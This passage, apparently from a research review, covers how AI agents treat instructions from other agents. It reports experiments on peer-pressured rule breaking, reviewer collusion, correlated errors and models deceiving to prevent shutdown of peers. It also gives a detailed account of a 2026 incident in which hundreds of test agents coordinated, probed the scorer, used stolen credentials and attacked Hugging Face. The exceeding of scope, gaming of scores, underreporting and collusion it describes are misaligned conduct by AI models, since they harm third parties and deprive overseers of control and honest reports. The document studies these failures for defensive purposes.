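Results from malicious instructions don't show how an agent will handle instructions that are faulty but not malicious. Safety training teaches models to recognise harm, and "Pay 50000 to account 4471" contains none. An agent that refuses every fraudulent order it recognises might still guess a missing account number to be helpful.

### Simulated tasks and scripted attackers

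Most of these experiments used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Even against a fixed set, a perfect score is limited evidence of reliability. A system with a true failure rate of 8% would still complete 36 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time. The laboratory's 36 runs were less informative than 36 independent runs because they used each of 12 messages three times.

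In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers talked to the agents themselves and improvised instead of running scripted attacks. The agents complied with most requests from researchers who had no connection with their owners. One agent disclosed 124 email records after a researcher built up a sense of urgency over several messages. The agents refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. These case studies don't give a refusal rate, but they suggest that agents are weakest against requests that seem ordinary, few of which would appear on a list of obviously dangerous commands.

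Simulations also provide little evidence of whether an agent halted safely. ASTRA's tools return prepared answers, so no bank transfer can be left half recorded. Triedman and colleagues modified the agent that runs code to exit just before running the attacker's program. Both choices make an experiment safe and repeatable, but they also give an agent that stops at a bad moment the same score as one that stops at a checkpoint.

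A model may also behave differently when a task resembles a test, as Claude Fable 5 may have done on AgentDojo. That could make a system look safer in an experiment than it would be in an office, where requests don't resemble tests.

The rates are specific to the model, the task and the way the agents are connected. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower the risk under different models, protocols or roles. Among the groups of four specialists, the star arrangement was the most dangerous in the browser and the least dangerous on the desktop. A company that wants to know how often its payment agent will refuse a bad order has to test that agent under its own controller, with its own permissions and message format. The test should include many legitimate payments to new suppliers, and the company should repeat it whenever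 it changes the model.

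## Experiments on agents that review or influence one another

A payment agent that handles bad orders well on its own may behave differently in a team, where it also reads what other agents write. One of them might be a reviewer that stops a bad payment, and another might have left a note saying it skipped a check last week. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents caught, overlooked or encouraged one another's bad operations, depending on fairly specific conditions.

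### Watching colleagues break a rule

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment that the security company Check Point ran in 2026. The researchers put an agent on a simulated finance team and asked it for a report. The report needed a file from a folder that the agent's instructions barred it from opening, so the agent could follow its instructions only by saying it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted all of these updates, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

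They also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule in roughly half the runs without any special pressure. The actual baseline rate differed between series, so each result needs to be compared with the baseline for its own series.

| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Baseline for that series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
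| Argued that obeying the rule cost more than breaking it | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

A teammate that reversed first posted that it would obey the rule, then reported in a later update that it had reconsidered and opened the file. It gave no reason and didn't ask the agent to do the same. A company that tested its agent only with arguments would therefore have concluded that the agent resists its colleagues' influence very well.

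Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, whereas an argument is easy to recognise as pressure. If so, the agent may have guessed that the restriction had ended, which is understandable when eight colleagues had just opened the folder. It may also have simply copied them. In either case, it should have asked whether the restriction still applied. The researchers could separate these explanations by having the teammates add that it does.

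The 98% figure comes from one model in one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted to leave the agent undecided. The behavior of an agent that was strongly inclined to obey at the start might change much less. Check Point sells software that blocks forbidden actions, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with six models and collected 20,111 submissions from coding agents. The exercises included a faulty automated test that the agents could report but had been told not to bypass. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw that a colleague's shortcut had been accepted broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

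The grading system's apparent approval contributed to the effect. This is a problem for shared records, because agents may learn from the same history that auditors use. If the payment agent can read that a colleague once paid a new supplier without a check and the bank accepted the payment, the entry serves as an example to follow. Someone should label known violations before other agents read them.

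Models differed greatly in Vaid's study. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted one violation.

Open encouragement does not always backfire as it did for Check Point. Seoul Shinmun's *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere gave six models 3,360 tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks included up to three bad influences: a colleague that advised skipping a safety procedure, a memory of past exceptions, and a boss who said to act now and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with no bad influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. These figures don't isolate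 the colleague's effect, and a boss's order can have a strong effect by itself.

### What an agent's own account leaves out

Check Point recorded more than 400 violations that came after at least one teammate had reversed its position on the rule, and the agent never named a teammate as a reason. In about 90% of cases, it opened the folder without any explanation. In the rest, it cited an unverified message that the restriction was over. In one run, the agent had earlier justified obeying the rule by noting that all its teammates agreed with it. After they reversed their position, it opened the folder without mentioning them.

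Teammates may not have caused all 400 violations, since the agent broke the rule in 44 of every 100 runs even with no reversals. With eight reversals, it broke the rule in 98 of every 100. If reversals never prevented a violation, they caused about 54 of those 98, or 55%. With four reversals, the same calculation gives 30 of 74, or 41%. An investigator looking at one violation can't tell whether reversals caused it.

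The "decision and reason" field in the payment agent's log would therefore often be empty or misleading. To find out whether colleagues influenced the agent, investigators need an ordered record of everything it read before it acted, which Laurmaa also recommends keeping. They could then run the agent many times both with and without the colleagues' messages. A difference in the rate of violations would show that the messages influence the agent, but it wouldn't establish what caused the original violation.

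Agents report what they did more reliably than why they did it. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the software company AE Studio. Coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution, but only to agents that gave up the token and ran an untrusted setup script. In 181 trials with this forum, agents leaked the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. With ordinary forums, they leaked the token in 2% of trials and never ran the script.

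Only 8 of 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when the researchers asked directly. In the script runs, 15 of 117 agents volunteered the information and 109 admitted it when asked. Asking every agent a few direct questions at the end of a task would add little work to an audit. Questions alone would have missed eight of the script runs, so the auditor should still compare the answers with a log the agent didn't write. An agent can also find an action in its transcript more easily than it can identify what led to its decision.

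### Labels that decide whose advice counts

Controllers also have to decide which of their subordinates to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, which found that controllers often adopted a subordinate's unsafe claim, tested how they choose. It used 1,890 tasks and eight models as controllers. The models ran in three harnesses, the programs that start agents and carry messages between them. The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and harness and collected 27,826 valid runs.

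In each task, the controller could consult four subordinate agents. The researchers secretly gave one of them a harmful goal, such as following instructions planted in a web page, while the other three worked for the user. The controller could not change files itself; only subordinates it had authorised could change them. It chose among them using a list that might show each agent's model, whether that model was top-tier or cheaper, and whether it came from the controller's own model family. The researchers could falsify these labels without changing the model behind them.

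| What happened to the risky agent or its advice | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Controller obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Controller gave the risky agent work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response determined the action taken | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Reversing the labels nearly tripled how often the controller obtained the risky response, but the effect on the action was much smaller, about seven percentage points. Even that effect may not come from the labels alone, because in the paper's worked examples the group of models changes together with the label, and some groups may have been more dangerous than others.

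The controllers still adopted or acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subordinate's evidence contradicted it. This is an average over the 16 systems, which ranged from 48.0% to 100%. A language model graded the runs, and human experts agreed with it on this measure in 92.7% of a sample of 96 runs.

Controllers that had to hear from all four agents adopted unsafe advice about half as often as those that could choose how many to consult, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. The extra agents often supported the bad advice. Evidence for it appeared in 64.5% of tasks, up from 39.0%, and evidence against it appeared in 35.2%, up from 16.2%.

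The researchers tested three remedies with one controller model, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores, but the harm left at the end, scored from 0 to 100, rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Requiring a check before any change barely affected final harm. Proving to the controller that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three harnesses, most clearly in one where it rose from 17.6 to 24.1. This is a warning about signed messages between agents, because a controller may mistake proof of who sent a piece of advice for a reason to follow it.

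### Checking the wording of a dangerous rule

In one run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a reviewer did its assigned job accurately but still missed the danger. The controller was GPT-5.6-Sol, and its two subordinates ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna. The user first asked for a harmless rule in the file of standing instructions that the agents keep between sessions. One subordinate wrote the rule, and the controller asked the other to confirm the rule's wording, position and formatting.

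In the next session, the user asked to widen the rule so that agents would skip permission checks for system folders, and the writer made the change. The reviewer again confirmed that the text was exact and in the right place, without considering what the rule would do. In the third session, the user asked to see a protected file of account passwords. Both subordinates advised against it this time, and the controller did not open the file. But nobody removed the rule, so it could still affect later sessions.

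The reviewer checked whether an agent had carried out an instruction. Somebody also needed to check whether the agent should have carried it out. Engineers call the first check verification and the second validation, and the two need different evidence. To verify the payment to the new supplier, a reviewer compares the order with the bank's record and finds $50,000 in both. To validate it, the reviewer needs the original bill, the list of approved suppliers, and the limits on what the requester may authorise.

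Verification would catch the dropped decimal point if the reviewer had the controller's original message. In the other three ways the payment could have come about, the transfer matches the order, and a company that counts completed reviews would record a successful check.

In this run, the controller wrote the reviewer's question. A hijacked controller could ask only whether the account number matches and then report truthfully that a second agent had checked the payment. The company should therefore write the reviewer's questions in advance and prevent the controller from changing them.

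In other runs, the reviewer itself did damage. In one, a worker and its reviewer both read a web page with a planted order to delete a file, and both obeyed. In another, the worker changed one file's permissions correctly, but the reviewer then followed a poisoned memory, made a different file writable by anyone, and reported that everything was fine. A reviewer with read-only file access could not have deleted the file or changed the permissions, although planted text could still have corrupted its verdict.

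A check can also fail because the reviewer's reply is lost. In one run, a controller asked one agent to inspect a software package while another installed it. A request limit kept the inspector's result from arriving, and the controller declared success after confirming only that the installed files existed. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the missing review should have stopped the installation.

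### Models that make the same mistakes

The formula for how often two reviewers both miss a bad operation, p² + ρp(1 − p), requires a value for ρ, the correlation between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the study of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cited, measured a related quantity, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

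Those percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. They are not values of ρ, because they don't show how often both models were wrong. Kim and colleagues do give that figure for one striking pair, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same answer on more than 99.8%, so each had a miss rate of about 0.22. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 0.22², or about 5%, of the questions. They actually both missed about 22%, so ρ was very close to 1, and the second model would have caught almost nothing that the first one missed.

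This is an extreme case, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A company that bought them from different suppliers to get independent reviews would have had no warning. It could have found out by testing both models on the same set of known errors.

Larger and more varied groups of models share fewer mistakes, though still many more than chance would produce. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models failed the same 1.6% of the questions. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.003% even if every model had missed half the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. Some questions in such tests may have wrong answer keys, which would make shared errors look more common than they are.

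On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody knows which model to believe on a given exam question. A company reviewing payments doesn't need to know which reviewer is right, because it can hold a payment if any of them objects. This rule uses knowledge that only a minority of reviewers have, but it also causes more false refusals.

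Shared errors also make reviewers lenient. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this pattern could arise because better models are right more often, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

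Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Upgrading the payment agent and its reviewer could therefore help less than expected. Suppose an upgrade halves each model's miss rate from 10% to 5% but raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.7. The joint miss rate would fall only from 3.7% to 3.6%. These values of ρ are invented, and correlations from exam questions may not apply to invoices, so a company would have to measure them on its own payments.

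### Reviewers with something to gain

Reviewers may also approve work they have not properly checked because they are rewarded for approving it. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents completed ten tasks and judged each other's work. The rules let an agent approve its partner's result only after seeing the complete log. But the agents could send at most 1,000 characters per turn, and the logs averaged 5,289, so they could never send a complete log. The pair earned a shared bonus for each verdict that matched the truth.

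The agents solved between 85% and 94% of the tasks correctly, so following the rule usually meant rejecting good work and losing the bonus. The pair broke the rule together at least once in 94% of the sequences, and in 66% of all rounds. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated this openly. With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent typically broke the rule first and the other followed after seeing it rewarded. Claude Opus 4.6 agents most often both broke the rule without discussing it, so monitoring their conversations for signs of a deal would have missed these violations.

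In most of these approvals, the work was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how many bad results such reviewers would let through. It also deliberately made the rule conflict with the reward. A company could easily do the same by accident, such as by asking a reviewer to read whole contracts through a program that cuts off long documents and scoring the reviewer on how few payments it delays. Ordinary code could reject any approval that arrives before the reviewer has received the full record.

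Models may also tend to protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found leading models spontaneously using deception, data theft and sabotage to prevent people from shutting down other models. The researchers named this behaviour "peer preservation". It could matter when one agent supervises another, because an honest report might lead the company to replace the agent under review. But a threat of shutdown is a much stronger prompt than a wrong invoice, so these results don't establish that a reviewer would hide ordinary errors. A company can reduce the risk by asking the reviewer whether a payment matches its bill and letting people decide what happens to the payment agent.

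The damage from a bad reviewer also depends on its powers. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, a blog post by computationalphilosopher, describes a group of agents writing simulation software with one faulty member. When the faulty agent was not the auditor, the coordinator wrote a program that restored the correct script whenever the faulty agent changed it, and the auditor kept a timed record of the changes. When the faulty agent was the auditor, it used its review authority to insert wrong calculations into all the others' main scripts. Teammates reversed the changes, but this was the most worrying version of the test. An auditor that could read the scripts but not edit them would have done far less harm. The post is one blogger's account and does not measure how often such failures occur.

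### When agents caught one another

The most encouraging result for peer review comes from a Google DeepMind experiment described in *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026). In the experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers told the agents not to cheat, but one agent found a way to make the checking system accept a trivial statement in place of the real problem. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, so the trick spread quickly. Other agents then examined the suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and suggested repairs.

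All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so agents can catch another agent's misconduct even when they share a model. The shared blind spots in Kim and colleagues' data concern questions that a model can't answer, whereas at least some of the agents here could recognise a false proof and objected to it. They also had a feedback system for complaints. In a real attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, no agent alerted OpenAI's researchers, according to an investigation covered by Gizmodo. Having a reporting channel may partly explain the difference, but the two settings differ in many other ways.

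Catching violations may not stop agents from attempting them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewing model rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rule. Rejection is therefore enough only when the action has to wait for approval. Warnings from agents that obeyed the rules limited the spread of violations in Vaid's networks, so it may help to send a reviewer's finding to the whole team as well as to the agent at fault.

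Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* describes 80 agents that ran in eight simulated worlds for 16 days while researchers planted malicious instructions. Some agents recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with the malicious material. In one case, agents saved a malicious web address in memory and visited it about 46 hours after the attack, so a reviewer who checked the system on the first evening would have found nothing wrong.

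Teams can also work around an agent that objects. In simulated companies built by Anthropic and the MATS research programme, some agents refused on ethical grounds to help prepare a proposal. UA.News' *Anthropic study flags ethical risks of AI agent teams* reports that the other agents could stop messaging them and continue with the willing ones. The article also describes an Emory and Stanford study in which teams did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The agents compromised between the expert's answer and those of the other members. If one reviewer has seen the original bill and three have not, asking all four to agree on a verdict could therefore lose the most useful opinion.

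*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* gives some support for using a reviewer from a different model family. The controller still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks when the correction came from a model in another family, compared with 24.0% when it came from one in the same family. The risk also spread less often when the correction arrived before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it arrived afterwards (56.5%). The researchers did not assign the timing of corrections at random, so easier cases may account for part of that gap. Every reviewer was a model, so the results don't show whether a human reviewer with the same evidence would have caught more problems.

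## Incident records: what agents did with instructions from other agents

In those experiments, researchers decided which agents would work together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart formed a team, gave one another assignments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of how they interacted is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the agents' messages and private reasoning.

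### A request for help

On July 7, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. Each test gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, but all could fetch software packages from the same internal store.

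One agent concluded that its task was impossible because the rest of the program never used the faulty code's output. It had noticed traces of other agents in the shared store, so it left a short message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

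No person had put any of these agents in charge of the others. OpenAI's Model Spec treats text that an agent finds through a tool as information rather than an instruction, so a message in the software store had no authority over the agent that read it. Many agents treated such messages as orders anyway. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some settings, which may explain why.

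### The chain of assignments

About ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and gave that agent all its notes. The second agent became the main coordinator. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 and 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active.

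The recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

One project shows how the chain worked. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI's software scored a finished task, but each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. One of them worked out that an agent could leave a small program behind to report to the board when scoring began. The coordinator, which nobody had appointed, read about the first attempts. It appointed other agents to continue them and told those agents to recruit volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets. After several failures, a program left by one recruit, which had taken the risk at the request of one of the appointed agents, sent back the start of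 the command that ran the scorer.

If the payment agent received an instruction through a chain like this, its log would trace the instruction only to another agent, with no request from the finance office. An agent that required a delegation token signed by a person would have had grounds to reject every assignment on the board.

### Pressure to take risks

Because some experiments could crash an agent or ruin its chance of completing its own task, recruiters looked for agents that seemed to have little to lose. Many agents had worked out their flags from public information and called themselves "poisoned", because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them.

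An agent called KAM1196A had promised to shut down its own target software as a test, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent asked it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, then weighed fairness and the value to others and decided to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it carried out the shutdown.

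In another case, a recruiter targeted an agent that still had a very large budget. The agent hesitated, but other agents told it to sacrifice its run, and it concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

Both agents were probably wrong about their chances. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, and an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out. The agents passed this belief to others on the board along with the assignments. They asked only one another about it, though a person who knew the system could have corrected them.

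Agents could still put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed leaving programs behind prepared a riskier version for its own run, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the other agents.

### Why agents joined the attack

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get private data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly.

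The investigators also had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
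| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset its target software | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, a rule against obeying other agents would not have prevented most of the attack, because three-quarters of these agents showed no sign of having been assigned to join. They read that there was a way in and decided for themselves that it might be useful. The payment agent likewise needs limits that apply whether an idea comes from the controller, a colleague's note or its own reasoning.

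Many agents knew that they were exceeding their scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another admitted the same, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the Check Point experiment, by contrast, the agent never named its teammates as a reason. METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness. It was common in that sample, but the sample is too small to show what share of the 700 had it.

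The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. All 533 agents had found the board and stayed on it, and they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI ran. Nobody ran the same agents without a board, or with one where several agents had objected early. The record therefore doesn't show whether the agents were influenced by each other or would have acted the same way alone.

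About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 533 agents that reached the same conclusion were therefore not making independent judgments. A different model might have produced many more refusals.

### The few refusals

METR describes only one agent that declined to take part at all. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as malicious and decided to avoid it.

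A second agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept exploring with credentials it had no right to use.

In a third case, an agent found email credentials on a computer that the agents had taken over, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its handle, the agent that objected was the one that had posted the Hugging Face credentials and found the first way in, so it had already gone far beyond the scope of its task before it objected.

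METR found that some other agents made small changes for ethical reasons, but concluded that such concerns rarely restrained agents. The agent that did not take part had no visible effect on the others. Triedman and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale, when one agent declined to write a malicious program and another wrote it instead.

Telling a person might have made more difference. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling someone, and none that did. Some thought it was not their task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to report them, including one that recognised evidence of a real security breach, noted that it had no user to tell, and decided not to use the secrets it had found. METR adds that even these agents did not look for a way to report.

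Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One saw a private key in a log and posted an urgent call to contain the leak. The post went to the agents most likely to have leaked the key.

### What HOLD, VETO and STOP protected

The agents were better at restraining one another when their own projects were at stake. They developed conventions for this, including HOLD (leave something alone), VETO (block a proposed action), STOP, and the title of "owner" for an agent responsible for a shared resource. METR counted 3,810 messages of this general kind, which included holds, plans, and claims to tasks. They made up about 5% of the messages it could classify, excluding files.

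In one case, a team of agents tried to cheat using a procedure that would please many engineering teams. They had built an easier version of their target software and stored it where they hoped the test system would load it. Only the owner could write to that location. When the file vanished and the owner did not answer, a teammate tested its own copy, looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, and announced a countdown to uploading it. Nobody vetoed the plan, so the teammate uploaded the copy. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and took over again.

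Other agents were less careful. One announced a riskier action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as approval. Another obtained credentials for an outside cloud service and reasoned that it could explore whatever they gave access to, because the board had placed no HOLD on them. Treating the lack of a HOLD as permission reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless it has been explicitly granted. The board couldn't have granted it anyway, since the credentials belonged to somebody else.

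Agents also protected their own runs by calling off experiments that were harming them. After one volunteer tried to force a reset and never reported back, others warned everyone not to repeat its method. In a separate project, an agent told others to stop a test after all the volunteers had stopped responding.

On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began signing important messages. Nineteen of them published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. The signatures identified who sent an order but did not give the order any authority. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

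Nearly all of METR's examples concern shared files, infrastructure or the agents' own survival. The email veto is the only example METR describes in detail in which the conventions protected an outsider. The agents had also read the limit people set in the test's instructions, which was to use only the intended flaw. They worked hard to get around that limit and made little effort to enforce it on one another.

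Still, the conventions show that agents like these can halt when another agent tells them to, and can wait even when they are inclined to proceed. A company could therefore let any agent place a HOLD on an action that exceeds the task's scope. Software outside the agents would have to enforce the HOLD, and only a person should be able to lift it.

### No accepted way to report an impossible task

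The board's first message came from an agent with an impossible task, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat also had one. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard. But METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the unsolved share, so either the estimate is too high, the two figures count different things, or models got some right answers in unintended ways.

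In May, OpenAI had given an agent in training a similar task, which depended on a file it could not reach. The agent left a note in the shared software store asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. By the end of the month, agents were using such notes to help one another reach the internet.

Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an accepted way for an agent to report that it could not do its task. The score depended on submitting the right flag, so an agent that honestly reported it could not capture one would presumably have scored the same as an agent that failed in any other way.

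This gives an agent that aims for a high score a reason never to stop. Suppose a correct report of impossibility earns a fraction r of full marks, and the agent puts the probability that the task is impossible at u. Reporting then scores ur on average, while cheating with a chance q of success scores q. If r is zero, any chance of cheating successfully gives a higher average score than an honest report. If r is one half and the agent is 90% sure, reporting scores 0.45 on average, so cheating does better only if it works more than 45% of the time. A penalty for getting caught would lower the average score from cheating.

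Credit for stopping can also produce false refusals. If r is one half, an agent that is only 30% sure its task is impossible earns 0.15 on average by saying so, so it does better to give up whenever its chance of solving the task is below 15%. The evaluator can discourage this by giving credit only for reasons that someone can check. The board's founder had such a reason: nothing used the output of the faulty code. Anyone with the source code could have confirmed this, and OpenAI would have learned that the test was broken.

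Ordinary work includes impossible tasks too. If the controller orders a payment but leaves out the account number, the payment agent cannot make it. A company that scores the agent only on the number of bills it pays gives it a reason to guess the account number. "Cannot proceed: account number missing" should count as a correct result, and the message should go to someone who can supply the number.

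### OpenAI's explanation and its changes to training

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the board.

Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that such probing had become more common as the run went on.

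OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool. In rare cases, agents learned to improvise other channels when that tool was switched off. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have withheld, rose sharply.

The full combination may have been rare, but its parts were not. OpenAI says that with so many training tasks, it is hard to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. Agents will therefore keep encountering impossible tasks, and what they learn to do in those cases matters more than fixing this particular test.

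The company plans several changes to training:

- It will add early training material on destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties.
- During reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for its results, it will use more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour.
- It will train models to be more honest about their abilities, uncertainty and possible failures.
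- It will train agents to withstand manipulation through channels that nobody has verified.
- It will set thresholds at which staff have to intervene in a training run.

Training for honesty comes closest to teaching an agent to say that it cannot do a task. But the plan mentions no reward for saying so, and without one the new training would still compete with a score that favours almost any other action. Training against unverified channels should help with the assignments on the board, but it may do less for the agents that joined the attack without an assignment.

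It is uncertain how far this applies to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, and with much lighter standing instructions than its products have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using its coding product's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original level. If that result holds up, the agents' instructions and software explain much of what they did. But OpenAI measured this itself and does not name the model it tested. It has also restricted access to the research model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the agents that mattered most.

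### An attack split into innocent-looking tasks

Each agent in the July attack could tell from its own instructions that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Agents in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, had less evidence that anything was wrong. The people in charge wanted the attack and split it into tasks that looked innocent. A subordinate agent given such a task can stay within its scope and still help cause the harm.

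The dishonest finance manager could do the same by having one agent register a new supplier, another file a contract, a third match an invoice to the contract, a fourth move money into the right budget, and the payment agent pay the invoice. Companies do all of these things every week, so an agent that automatically refused any one of them would refuse a lot of honest work.

Suppose that one job in 1,000 is an attack, and that each of the five tasks is three times as common in attacks as in honest jobs. An agent that sees one task should put the chance of an attack at about 0.3%. A reviewer who sees all five can multiply the five factors of 3 to get 243, which raises the chance to about 20%. If everyone halts at 5%, the reviewer would stop the job but all five agents would proceed. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent evidence. Real tasks tend to come in bundles, which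 would reduce the reviewer's advantage without improving any agent's estimate.

The person in charge can also choose tasks that are as common in honest work as in dishonest work. No single task is then evidence of the plan, and only the way the tasks fit together might reveal it. The browser specialists in Hagag and colleagues' experiment, which refused almost nothing, were nearly in this situation.

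A refusal is also a minor setback for someone who has divided a task among agents, since they can divide it again or send it to another agent. A report of the refusal is useful only if it reaches someone who can see the other tasks and does not answer to the person who set them.

The company that supplies the model may be able to see the tasks together, since every task sent from one customer's account passes through its systems. But an attacker who spreads the tasks over several accounts, or over models from several companies, can leave the supplier seeing no more than each agent did.

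## Incident records: what logs and audits caught and missed

OpenAI could see almost everything in the Hugging Face attack because it ran the agents, controlled the machines they worked on and stored their transcripts. But it did not learn of its agents' role until July 20, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

### From the first sighting to the shutdown

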